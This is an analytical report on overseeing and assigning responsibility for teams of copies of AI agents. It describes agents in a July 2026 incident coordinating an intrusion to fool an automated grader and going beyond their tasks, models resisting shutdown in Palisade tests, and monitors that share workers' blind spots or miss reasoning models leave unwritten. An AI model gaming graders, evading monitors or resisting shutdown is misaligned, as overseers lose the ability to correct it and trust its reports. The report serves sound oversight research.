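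Suppose three monitors each miss 100 of every 1,000 faults. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same fault with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so about one fault in 1,000 gets through. If they always miss the same faults, 100 get through, and the second and third monitors catch nothing extra. Copies of one model probably fall in between. If 80 of each monitor's 100 misses are faults that the model never recognises and the other 20 are chance errors, three copies together still miss about 80.

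It matters even more whether the monitor makes the same mistakes as the workers. Suppose a team makes 1,000 mistakes and corrects the 900 that it notices. A monitor that misses 10% of mistakes independently of the team would catch about 90 of the remaining 100. A monitor with exactly the same blind spots as the team would catch none of them, although it would have scored 90% in a test that used all 1,000. A company that tests its monitor on ordinary mistakes could therefore greatly overestimate how much the monitor adds to a team of the same model. The monitor may also miss problems in how the copies divide their work. If B and C saw nothing wrong with letting A review its own code, a fourth copy may not either.

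Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' errors overlap. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two monitors that each catch 90% of faults will both catch or both miss a fault 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree 91% of the time, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Both then miss 5.5% of faults, instead of the 1% they would both miss if their errors were independent. The researchers' version of the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each answer.

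Earlier research found that models rate their own answers too highly. Goel and colleagues tested whether having a different model do the judging is enough to fix this. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in two forms. They used the multiple-choice form to measure how accurate each model was and how similar its answers were to a judge's. In the other form, the models wrote their own answers, and nine judge models marked them right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

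Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly (51%, compared with 41%). Some of the correlation arose because accurate models tend to resemble one another. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge.

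A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The judges could have done this without favouring related models. A monitor deciding whether a copy's work is correct has the same problem. It does better if it can run a test or read a budget meter, because it then doesn't have to rely on its own judgement.

Choosing a monitor from another company may help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the researchers don't know the main cause. They tested open models from 2024 or earlier on multiple-choice questions, so their figures may not apply to current agents. Still,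 Beaumaster and Schrater found the same kind of overlap in Hanabi experiments with much newer models, including teams of different Claude models.

A weaker model can sometimes help because it is different from the stronger one. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already specialised in the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points from 75.1%, and they gained most on tasks where the two models' errors differed. The experiment tested training rather than auditing, but it suggests that a company shouldn't choose a monitor on accuracy alone.

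Economic theory partly supports the opposite view. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models a designer who chooses how many agents to employ and how to reward them. A supervising agent can monitor their performance, and it gets clearer information the more effort it spends. But the supervisor has its own interests, so the designer has to give it incentives too. Ray proves that when conditions change, such as when uncertainty increases, the designer should change the size of the team and leave the rewards alone. If this holds for real teams, no single number of agents, such as Davenport's ten, is right for all conditions.

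Ray also finds it efficient to pair the best supervisors with the best workers. But with language models, the best available supervisor for a team of copies may be another copy of the same model, which is also the supervisor most likely to share the workers' blind spots. Ray lists its assumption of identical workers as a limitation, though the assumption suits a team of copies well. The theory's treatment of rewards fits them less well, because nobody can pay a bonus to a copy that stops existing when its job is done.

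### What AI monitors can detect

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that monitoring can detect. Copies may divide work badly even if none of these problems appears in any single copy's work. In the login job, each copy did the tasks it had taken, so a monitor that read the three transcripts separately might find nothing to report. To detect the bad division, it would need to read them together, along with the message board and the budgets, and apply a rule or question about the whole team.

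A company also needs to know how much its monitor misses. When AISI used a monitor to look for cheating in its tests, it checked the monitor against cases people had identified by hand, and still treated the results as a minimum. Suppose people find 50 cases in a set of transcripts and the monitor flags 45 of them. The monitor misses about 10%, so if it correctly flags 180 cases elsewhere, the true number there is probably about 200. This estimate is too low if people and the monitor both overlook the subtle cases. Even so, checking 50 cases is a practical way for a few people to supervise a monitor that reads millions of words.

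Monitors may soon have less written reasoning to read. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected. One of these properties is the agent's need to write down its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take such a student about 6 minutes.

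Deciding which copy should write the tests takes far less thought than a 40-minute maths problem. A current model could probably decide without writing down why, so the transcript would show only the choice. Auditors of a team's division of work may therefore run into this limit earlier than auditors looking for long, complicated plans.

Models also often recognise tests. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. An auditor who reruns a job to see how copies divide it therefore can't assume that they would divide it the same way in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they are told that a monitor is watching. Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledge that their newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones.

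AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where unusual behaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. The July agents discussed their plans openly for days, so a monitor would have had plenty to find. It would have been much less likely to explain why one copy silently took the first task on a list.

### What outsiders can see and publish

An outside assessor has less reason than an employee to excuse the company, but she can examine only what she has access to. Passi and Singh think companies should secure audit rights before they adopt an agent system. These rights would include access to incident logs, an independent assessment, and rules on how long the vendor stores data and what it must disclose. Otherwise the audit depends on the vendor's goodwill after something has gone wrong. A large customer can probably insist on such terms more easily than a small one.

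The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Passi and Singh want the term to cover work done by an unsound method as well as security breaches. In the login job, nothing broke and nobody lost data, so under a definition limited to breaches, an outsider would have no right to ask why the copy that wrote the code had also reviewed it.

Even a government assessor may depend on developers' cooperation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to contribute its expertise to standards that the industry develops with governments and others, and is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Companies may share more with an institute that works with them than with one that gives orders, but the institute then has little recourse if a company refuses.

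The timing of an assessor's access also affects what she can learn. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before a model's release, monitoring during its use and investigations after an incident. An assessor who comes only before release or after an incident can't learn the copies' budgets and waiting tasks unless the company stored them. An embedded assessor, an outsider who works inside the company long-term, could ask for the missing data while a job is still running. But she might come to see things as the staff do, and she would lose her access if the company ended the arrangement.

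An assessor's access is of limited use to the public if she can't publish what she learns. After OpenAI's redactions, the July report describes the agents' budgets only as "large" or "small". Developers have good reasons to withhold some facts, such as security details and customers' data, but they could agree beforehand to release figures that explain a decision without revealing much else. For example, the ratio between two agents' budgets would help readers judge why one took over from the other, without disclosing either amount.

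Outside assessors also have more material than they can read, so they too need AI to read it for them. A model from another developer would be a more independent reader than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was in the July investigation, but the overlap Goel and colleagues found suggests the gain may be modest. Using another developer's model would also mean sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, unless the assessors ran a downloadable model on the company's own computers.

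## Does responsibility fall on one copy or on the collective?

A good audit might show that copy A claimed the job of reviewing its own code for security, and that copies B and C read the claim and did not object. The auditor would then have to decide how much responsibility for the result falls on A, how much on B and C, and whether some falls on the team as a whole. Philosophers and political scientists have asked such questions about governments and companies for decades.

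### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues recount in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that developers can dismiss failures as bugs, that people blame the computer, and that companies own software without being liable for it. Blaming one copy of an AI agent for a collective decision is a new way of blaming the computer.

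Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that the problem is easier to solve than it looks. People are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. An investigator may find nobody if she asks who caused an oil spill, but several people if she asks who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, it may be unclear who caused the bad division of the login job, but somebody wrote instructions that let a copy review its own code. That person could say that nobody foresaw what A would do. Thompson would not accept this excuse for a common kind of fault, because a competent official should expect such faults and take precautions.

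Even so, the individuals' combined responsibility can seem smaller than the harm. Braham and van Hees (2009) object in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers are too quick to find such a shortfall, mainly because of their methods. A more exact measure of each member's part would make it easier to check whether there is a shortfall.

### A number for each member's share

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose one. If a member's act helped cause an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

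1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could cost him the victory. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. When he wins by 6 to 5, any one of his six voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

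These shares measure how close each act came to being decisive, so they don't have to add up to 1. They add up to 6 in the close vote and about 1.8 in the unanimous one. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

The measure also covers silence, which the usual methods of failure attribution leave out. If one objection would have moved the security review from A to C, then A's claim, B's silence and C's silence each have a degree of 1, because changing any of them would have changed the outcome. If two objections were needed, A's claim has a degree of 1 and each silence has a degree of 1/2. The degrees therefore depend on the team's rule for objections as well as on what the copies did.

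A copy may have had no way of knowing that its silence mattered. Chockler and Halpern account for this kind of uncertainty with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the agent's average degree of responsibility across all the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how probable it thought each one. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

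An agent's degree of responsibility and degree of blame can be very different on a crowded message board. In July, one agent announced that it would go ahead with a plan unless somebody vetoed it within about 40 seconds. If a single veto would have stopped the plan, every agent that could have posted one has a degree of responsibility of 1, even if there were hundreds of them. An agent that was unaware of the plan has a degree of blame of 0. An auditor could also ask what the agent would have known had it read the board as it should. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who fails to check a patient's blood pressure before prescribing a drug.

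Neither number settles who is morally responsible, because the definitions leave out intentions and the other options an agent had.

### When any copy would have done the same

Suppose B or C would have claimed both the coding and the review if A had not. The code would still have had no independent reviewer, so in one sense A's claim made no difference.

Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it first, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the only alternative the analyst may consider is that Billy doesn't throw, and 1 if the analyst may also imagine that Billy throws and misses. The first version suits the copies better because the others really would have stepped in. If copy A acts and n other copies were ready to do the same thing, the outcome would have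 depended on A only if all n hadn't been ready. A's share of responsibility is therefore 1/(n + 1), which is 1/3 in a team of three and 1/1,200 in a group of 1,200.

A's share would therefore shrink every time the company started another such copy, even though A did the same thing. That would be an absurd way to measure guilt, but it is useful in engineering. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to assess how well a system tolerates faults, because a system in which no part has a high degree of responsibility can keep working when one part fails. Bad behaviour can also continue when one part is removed. If A's share of a bad outcome is 1/1,200, removing A will not prevent it.

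If any other copy in A's place would have done what A did, blaming A explains little, and the cause lies in the weights, training and instructions that the copies share. This could be called the substitution argument. It is about explanation and doesn't excuse anyone. A hired killer is just as guilty even if somebody else would have taken the job. But a court can put the killer on trial, and he may behave differently afterwards. A copy that has stopped running can't be tried or change its behavior, so for copies the explanation is usually what matters.

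The words "in A's place" can mean two things. If the other copy also gets A's whole context, the argument's premise is almost true by definition, because little except chance can then make the two copies differ. If the other copy gets A's opportunity but keeps its own context, the premise may well be false. An auditor who can restore the job to the moment before A's claim could test both meanings. She could run 100 copies with A's context and 100 with B's, and count how many claim both the coding and the review. These are some results she might get:

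| Claim both jobs with A's context | Claim both jobs with B's context | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | Something all the copies share | The instructions or the training |
| 95 | 10 | Something A had read or done | What each copy gets to see |
| 5 | 5 | Chance | Add a check that blocks the rare bad choice |

All three results show the engineer what to repair, but none is a reason to consider A a worse copy than B.

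### When context and role made a difference

Some events in July support the substitution argument. Two agents thought of personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently independently, so the idea probably didn't depend on either of them. As the leading agent's share of the assignments fell, other agents took over much of the coordination.

Differences in position mattered too. Policy Tensor (2026), in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, asks how a hierarchy could develop in "what was essentially a flat world". Some agents had identical tasks and formed teams with what the investigators called "exact duplicates". In one such pair, the newer agent had a much larger budget, so it took over the older agent's research. Any copy with that task and budget might have done the same, so the newer agent's position explains the takeover. The weights alone don't explain it, because with equal budgets the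 older agent would have had much less reason to hand over its work, even with the same training.

Most agents on the board probably ran on the same weights, yet a few declined to join the intrusion and one vetoed a manipulative email. So it isn't true that any copy would have done the same. An investigator who attributed everything to the shared weights would have no reason to read the transcripts of these agents closely, although they may show what leads the model to stop.

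### Can a group be an agent?

If no single copy explains the outcome, perhaps the group is responsible. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a theory of group agency, according to which a well-organised collective can be an agent in its own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as having goals. If an explanation requires a property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real, so we have a provisional reason to think that firms and states really are agents.

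An agent in this sense must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals. A firm that expects demand to rise, wants higher profits and builds a factory meets all three conditions. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not. In List's view, workers on strike and villagers who together provide something for the village do not meet them either, because they act jointly but the agents are still the individuals.

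List describes group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social instead of electronic. A team of copies that met his conditions for group agency would therefore be an artificial agent made up of artificial agents. Unlike a company, it would have no people as members, since people only build and start the copies.

### A view that most members reject

List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that a group's views can't always be formed by adding together its members' views. In one of their examples, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

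| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are not. If the court votes on the first two questions and draws the conclusion that follows, it finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. If it votes only on the last question, it finds him not liable, but it can't justify that verdict by the majority's answers to the first two. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

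In another example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the device would work, and a majority thinks the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three vote against the sacrifice. If the group reasons from its majority views, it will approve the sacrifice even though every member opposes it.

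List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always give consistent and complete group judgments if it accepts every combination of rational individual judgments, treats all members alike, and settles every question by the same rule from the members' answers to that question alone. To be consistent, a group must give up one of these conditions. If it then acts on a view that few or none of its members hold, it may be unreasonable to hold the members responsible for it.

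A team of copies could have the same problem. Suppose a harness polls three copies on whether the tests are adequate and whether the security review is sound, then releases the code if a majority says yes to each question. If the copies answer as the judges did, the harness will release code that two of the three would have held back. The person who chose the voting rule would have contributed more to the release than either of those two copies.

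However, this can happen only if the copies disagree. If three members judge two questions independently and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, the judges' pattern occurs in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. If the members always answer alike, it never occurs, and the group's view is every member's view. Copies of one model fall somewhere between these two cases, so the dilemma is a weaker reason to believe in a group mind separate from its members for them than for a panel of people.

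### Was the message board an agent?

In October 2026, Matija Franklin of Google DeepMind interviewed List about groups of AI agents for *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026). Franklin asked whether the year's incidents were early signs of group agency or whether the groups were still collections of individual agents. List called the incidents scary for society and fascinating to study, then described an experiment with multiple-choice exams at the University of Maryland to show how groups can outperform their members. A colleague invented a "plurality student" who always gave the most common answer in the class, and this student did far better on average than the real ones.

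A group can get such impressive results by pooling its answers without being an agent. The plurality student, for example, has no goals and takes no actions. Copies also gain less from pooling than people do, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

List argues that a group agent must meet three further conditions to be responsible. It must be able to make moral judgments about its options and respond to them, have the information it needs to make those judgments, and have control over what it does. Many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees to help them meet these conditions. Outsiders can challenge such a company with moral reasons and get a reasoned answer, a quality Pettit calls being "conversable".

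The evidence from July is mixed on all six conditions:

| Condition | For the board as a group agent | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Represents its environment | Agents shared findings and formed common beliefs about the grader | Nothing settled what the board as a whole believed |
| Has goals | Most of the work went into fooling the grader | Each agent wanted this mainly for its own task |
| Acts on its goals | Assignments, file owners and commands helped hundreds of agents work together | Agents could ignore all of these |
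| Makes and follows moral judgments | A veto stopped an email that one agent judged to be manipulative | Many agents had doubts about the intrusion and continued |
| Has the information it needs | Many agents recognised that the intrusion was outside their task | Agents relied on a false belief about the grader |
| Has control | Agents could refuse or stop | Nobody could make the others stop |

List's test is whether an explanation has to refer to the group. Most of the intrusion doesn't seem to require that, because the agents' individual motives explain most of why they joined. The board as a whole therefore looks more like List's villagers than like a firm.

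Some smaller teams came closer. When a shared file disappeared from one team, an agent restored it by following the team's rule about owners and a precedent for emergencies. It's hard to explain the agent's action without mentioning the team's rules. But even this team had nobody who could answer for the whole group. An outsider who posted a moral objection on the board would have received replies from individual agents, none of whom could have committed the others to anything.

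### Swarm or tribe?

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, thinks "swarm" is the wrong word for what happened in July. Ants and birds form swarms by reacting to their neighbours, without leaders or a common plan, whereas people form tribes, which depend on shared knowledge. According to Morris, our ancestors first imitated their peers, which created norms. They then emulated prestigious people, which created ideals and a willingness to sacrifice for the group, and finally kept up traditions, which created lasting institutions.

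Morris finds all three steps in the July records. The agents invented commands such as HOLD and VETO, and some gave up their budgets after another agent argued that they had "nothing left to lose". When impersonators appeared, agents began using proofs of identity. He considers a tribe much more powerful than a swarm.

The comparison fits the commands well. Ants that follow a scent don't announce a plan and wait for objections. The sacrifices are weaker evidence, because some agents believed their own tasks were already lost, and helping others was one of the less common reasons for joining the intrusion. Morris also writes that agents rewrote the record to present their past actions favourably, as people do to protect their reputation. But in the cases the investigators found, the reasons the agents gave always concerned the automated grader.

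His claim about institutions is the hardest to judge. The July board lasted less than two weeks, too short to tell whether its customs would have endured. If Mowshowitz is right that one of the board's customs came from an earlier wiki, that custom outlived the group that started it, as a tribal custom would. But copies can also inherit habits through training, without a tribe to pass them on, and OpenAI found that its training had reinforced the copies' habit of contacting each other.

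Even a real tribe might not be a group agent, because people can share customs and admire the same leaders without deciding anything together. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts group agency with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. That account may fit the board better, since it doesn't require an extra agent above the individuals. Morris's distinction matters more for prevention. If the agents react only to their neighbours, engineers can change what each one sees, but if they follow norms and respected leaders, one persuasive message can affect hundreds of them.

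### A group that dissolves and has nothing to lose

A group of copies usually breaks up when the run ends. It can still be an agent, because none of List's three conditions requires an agent to last. A committee that exists for a week can hold views and act on them. But the group is hard to hold accountable, because by the time an auditor has questions, nobody is left to answer for it. By contrast, the Catholic Church, which List mentions in the interview as one of the oldest surviving group agents, can still apologise for something it did centuries ago.

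The group also has nothing to lose. A court can take a company's assets or, as List suggests, a regulator can restrict its permits. In the interview, he asks what the equivalent would be for AI, which normally owns nothing. During a run, the company operating the agents could threaten to cut their budgets, but this would have the least effect on agents that had almost used theirs up. In July, a recruiter looked for such agents when it wanted volunteers for risky experiments.

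The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom List quotes, argues that we can't hold a machine responsible because we can't punish it. He was writing about autonomous weapons, and he opposed using them because he thought it would be unfair to blame an officer for actions the officer couldn't control, and unfair to the victims if nobody was responsible. Most companies probably won't give up AI agents for less dangerous work, so somebody has to take responsibility for the copies.

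A developer could retrain the model or stop using it, but this is more like a repair than a punishment. It would affect every future copy, including those that would have refused to take part. Thompson accepts that organisations can be responsible, but he raises a similar objection to blaming only the organisation. Its members would then be either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

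### When nobody seems to be responsible

Those who want to hold groups responsible worry about responsibility gaps. List adopts Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a gap exists when an entity that can act, but that we don't consider responsible, does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and an ordinary person who did the same thing would have been responsible.

A standard example of a responsibility gap is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures and was sloppy at every level. But the law didn't hold the company responsible, or any individual to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that holding organisations responsible, as well as their members, can avoid some of these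 gaps.

He doesn't think wanting to close a gap makes a group responsible. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, and nobody concludes that the hurricane is to blame. So the gap is a reason to ask whether the July agents met his conditions, but it can't make up for the conditions they failed to meet.

The gap may also be smaller than it seems. List names three roles through which people can become responsible for what an AI system does. In the login job, the engineer had an enacting role if she knowingly operated the system and approved the result. The company that allowed the copies to divide the work had an authorising role. The developer that trained the model had a design role, as did whoever wrote the copies' instructions. Together, they may be responsible for everything that went wrong, in which case there is no gap.

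There would be a true responsibility gap only if everyone involved had been careful. The philosopher Andreas Matthias thinks such gaps will occur, because people can't predict what a learning machine will do and so can't fairly be held responsible for it. List agrees that gaps are possible but replies that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse people. He compares designers with parents, who normally can't be held responsible for what their adult children do. But a company that can start a thousand copies of an agent, choose what each one knows and stop them all when something goes wrong has far more control over the result than parents do, even if it can't predict each copy's choices. Before the July intrusion, employees had also seen earlier message boards, so nobody could say that everyone involved had done everything they should.

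List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on the responsibility. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability can plausibly fill a gap only where there is an independent reason to hold a group responsible.

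### Responsibility for how the copies are organised

Thompson recommends focusing on the design of the organisation rather than on past outcomes. After a failure, investigators should work out which errors individuals made and which the structure made likely. The organisation should then appoint specific people to monitor and correct the structure, so that if it fails again, everyone will know who was supposed to prevent it. He admits the irony of adding more people to solve the problem of many hands, but these people would have clearly defined duties.

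One person could be responsible for the rules by which a team of copies divides its work. She would decide whether a copy may review its own code, how many objections block a claim, how long a proposal stays open and how much budget each copy gets. She would have to answer for a rule that made a bad choice likely, and for leaving it in place after the first warning, but not for every choice a copy makes.

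She would still need to know what each copy did. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately avoiding blaming individuals. It described a "failure of imagination" and said that information had not been shared, but not who had failed to share it, so readers couldn't tell which jobs to redesign. An incident report that said only "the agents failed to coordinate" would have the same weakness. Investigators have to trace the choice to A to find out that A had read the login code first and that B was nearly out of budget, even if they never blame A.

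This works best when one company runs all the copies. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes the July agents as one population with one owner, and expects that agents from many owners will soon bargain with each other routinely. If such a bargain harms someone, each company may be able to explain what its own agents did, but none may have the authority to put the result right.

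## Who answers in law for what the copies decide?

A court needs a defendant who can pay, obey an order or go to prison. A copy of a model owns nothing, and it may have stopped running before the hearing. Some lawyers would therefore hold the people and companies behind the copies responsible. Others would create a new kind of company, run by AIs, that victims can sue.

### Which AI did it?

The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein open *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. A householder lets Claude speed up the home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with a GPT model, some small Qwen models and the house's Alexa. After twenty minutes Alexa offers to show the technical details, and the householder declines. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network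 without permission.

The householder asks Claude to find out what happened. The Qwen copies stopped running months ago, and the other AIs insist they followed their instructions. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection, but nobody says the agent was theirs. It might have been one of the seventeen copies or worked for MeshBoost, an outside service the AIs consulted.

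Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity an investigator might want to establish. Thin identity links an AI's action to the person or company behind it, much as banks have to link accounts to real customers. This can be hard because anyone who uses AI agents risks being sued over them, and so has a reason to hide the link. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another, so that the law can penalise the one that did the harm.

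They argue that the law needs thick identity because owners can't watch every decision. If a Walmart employee commits a murder that no manager ordered or could have foreseen, fining Walmart does little good. The law punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. In their view, an AI agent that pursues its own goals is in a similar position.

Courts have to know which AIs share goals to penalise the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that blames Anna for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, courts have to punish both, because otherwise Anna will willingly take the punishment so that Betty can keep the gains.

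Copies of one model could resemble either pair. A copy told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen may be rivals for the same money. Copies with identical instructions may not care which of them succeeds. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research as evidence that some models do care about their copies. In those tests, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. The evidence is weak because the models were also told they would "never run again", and that dramatic wording may have had its own effect.

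Legal responsibility is also hard to assign because an agent can receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original remains, and because two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Nobody can yet reliably read those goals from the weights.

Courts have faced a similar problem with people. In a Brazilian paternity case that the article mentions, a DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support. It could do this because each twin was a person with his own legal duties, whereas an order against all seventeen copies of Claude would produce no money.

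### A company that AIs run

The solution that Arbel and colleagues propose is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. People would own it, and a public register would list them. AIs would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. One AI would start with a master key, a secret code that lets it sign for the company, and could give other agents tokens that allow them to do only certain things. For the internet job, the article suggests permissions like these:

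| Agent | What its token allows |
|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Inspect the network settings, but not change them |
| Copy 5 | Look into outside services, but not pay for them without permission |
| Copy 12 | Approve purchases of up to $100 |
| GPT model | Read the settings and give advice |
| Qwen models | View nearby routers and take notes |

Suppose copy 12 pays MeshBoost $40 for a faster connection, which turns out to run through the contractor's network. MeshBoost checks copy 12's token against the public register before accepting the money. When the FBI investigates, it traces the signature on the payment to that token, the token to the master key, and the key to the A-corp and its owner.

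The contractor can then sue the A-corp without proving which copy had the idea. The A-corp can't defend itself by arguing that copy 12 exceeded its instructions, because whatever an agent does with the company's credentials counts as the company's own act. Ordinary employers can sometimes use that defence. A California court accepted it from a hospital whose employee had committed a sexual assault, because the assault was not part of the job.

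With an A-corp, the victim therefore does not need to know how the copies divided the work. An engineer who wants to prevent the next intrusion still does. She can learn from the signatures that copy 12 made the payment and had permission to do so. But if the seventeen copies had discussed the plan on a message board, she would need to read the board to find out which copy proposed it and why none objected.

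Signatures also exist only where somebody requires them. MeshBoost might check a token before taking a payment, but the contractor's network never required one from the house. If the copies had found the connection themselves, there might be no signature to trace. Arbel and colleagues recognise this problem in accidents between strangers, such as an AI-operated vehicle hitting a pedestrian. They think the law should eventually make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that act in public, and require businesses to check agents' credentials. That would expose more unregistered agents, but an agent that enters a network without permission can also avoid registering.

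### Shell companies and incentives

An A-corp's owner would normally lose no more than she had invested in it. Courts could make her pay more if she had given the company too little money for its activities, mixed its money with her own or used it to hide a fraud. She would also remain liable for any wrong she had ordered, and a developer would remain liable for negligently creating a harmful AI.

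Suppose the contractor loses $200,000 and the A-corp owns $5,000. The contractor recovers 2.5% of its loss unless it persuades a court that $5,000 was too little for a company whose agents could reach other people's networks. Arbel and colleagues say courts should be quick to accept such arguments, but they don't propose a minimum amount of capital. A minimum, or compulsory insurance, would spare many victims from having to argue in court that the company had too little capital.

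Too little capital also weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a $300 check would lower the chance of the $200,000 loss by one percentage point. The check is worth $2,000 to society, so the copies should make it. But the A-corp can lose only its $5,000, so the check saves it $50 on average, and an AI that cares only about the company's money will skip it.

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime and would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that countries can demand registration in exchange for access to their markets and computing power. They also expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage owners from creating one for every copy. That cost would have to be fairly high, because a swindler who can abandon a $5,000 company after every fraud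 may treat the loss as an ordinary expense.

The scheme also assumes that AIs will respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues argue that any goal takes resources, especially computing power, so an AI that manages a company has a reason to protect the company's assets, whether or not it feels fear. They say that it will give broad permissions only to agents it trusts, and that companies whose AIs work against each other will run out of money while better organised ones survive. Their online simulation lets readers watch models change their decisions as the expected penalties change.

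Copies of an agent can respond more easily to a penalty stated in their prompt than to a fine imposed three months after they stop running. The agents of July 2026 were trying to pass a test that would be over within days, so a fine in October would have come too late to affect it. The threat of a fine should work better on an AI that runs a warehouse for years and needs money for next month's stock. Even then, according to a footnote in the article, an owner who dislikes the AI's goals could pay all the assets out to herself and close the company. That would remove the AI's reason to be careful, and possibly the victims' compensation too.

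Whether owners would escape blame depends on what they could have prevented. Arbel and colleagues think that punishing the householder would deter nobody, since she couldn't have supervised all those agents. But she declined to look at the details, and someone decided that the copies could change her connection without approval. Arbel and colleagues write that they are "not dogmatists about limited liability" and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. They also promise to discuss criminals who switch identities and catastrophes that happen only once, but they don't address either directly in their section on objections. Both matter here, because competition can weed out bad companies only after they have done harm.

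### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina may become the first country to test a similar idea. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to replace its 1972 company law. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, says a company could operate entirely through AI agents or other autonomous software if its name included the word "Automated". President Javier Milei promoted the plan in the *Financial Times*. Such a company could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*.

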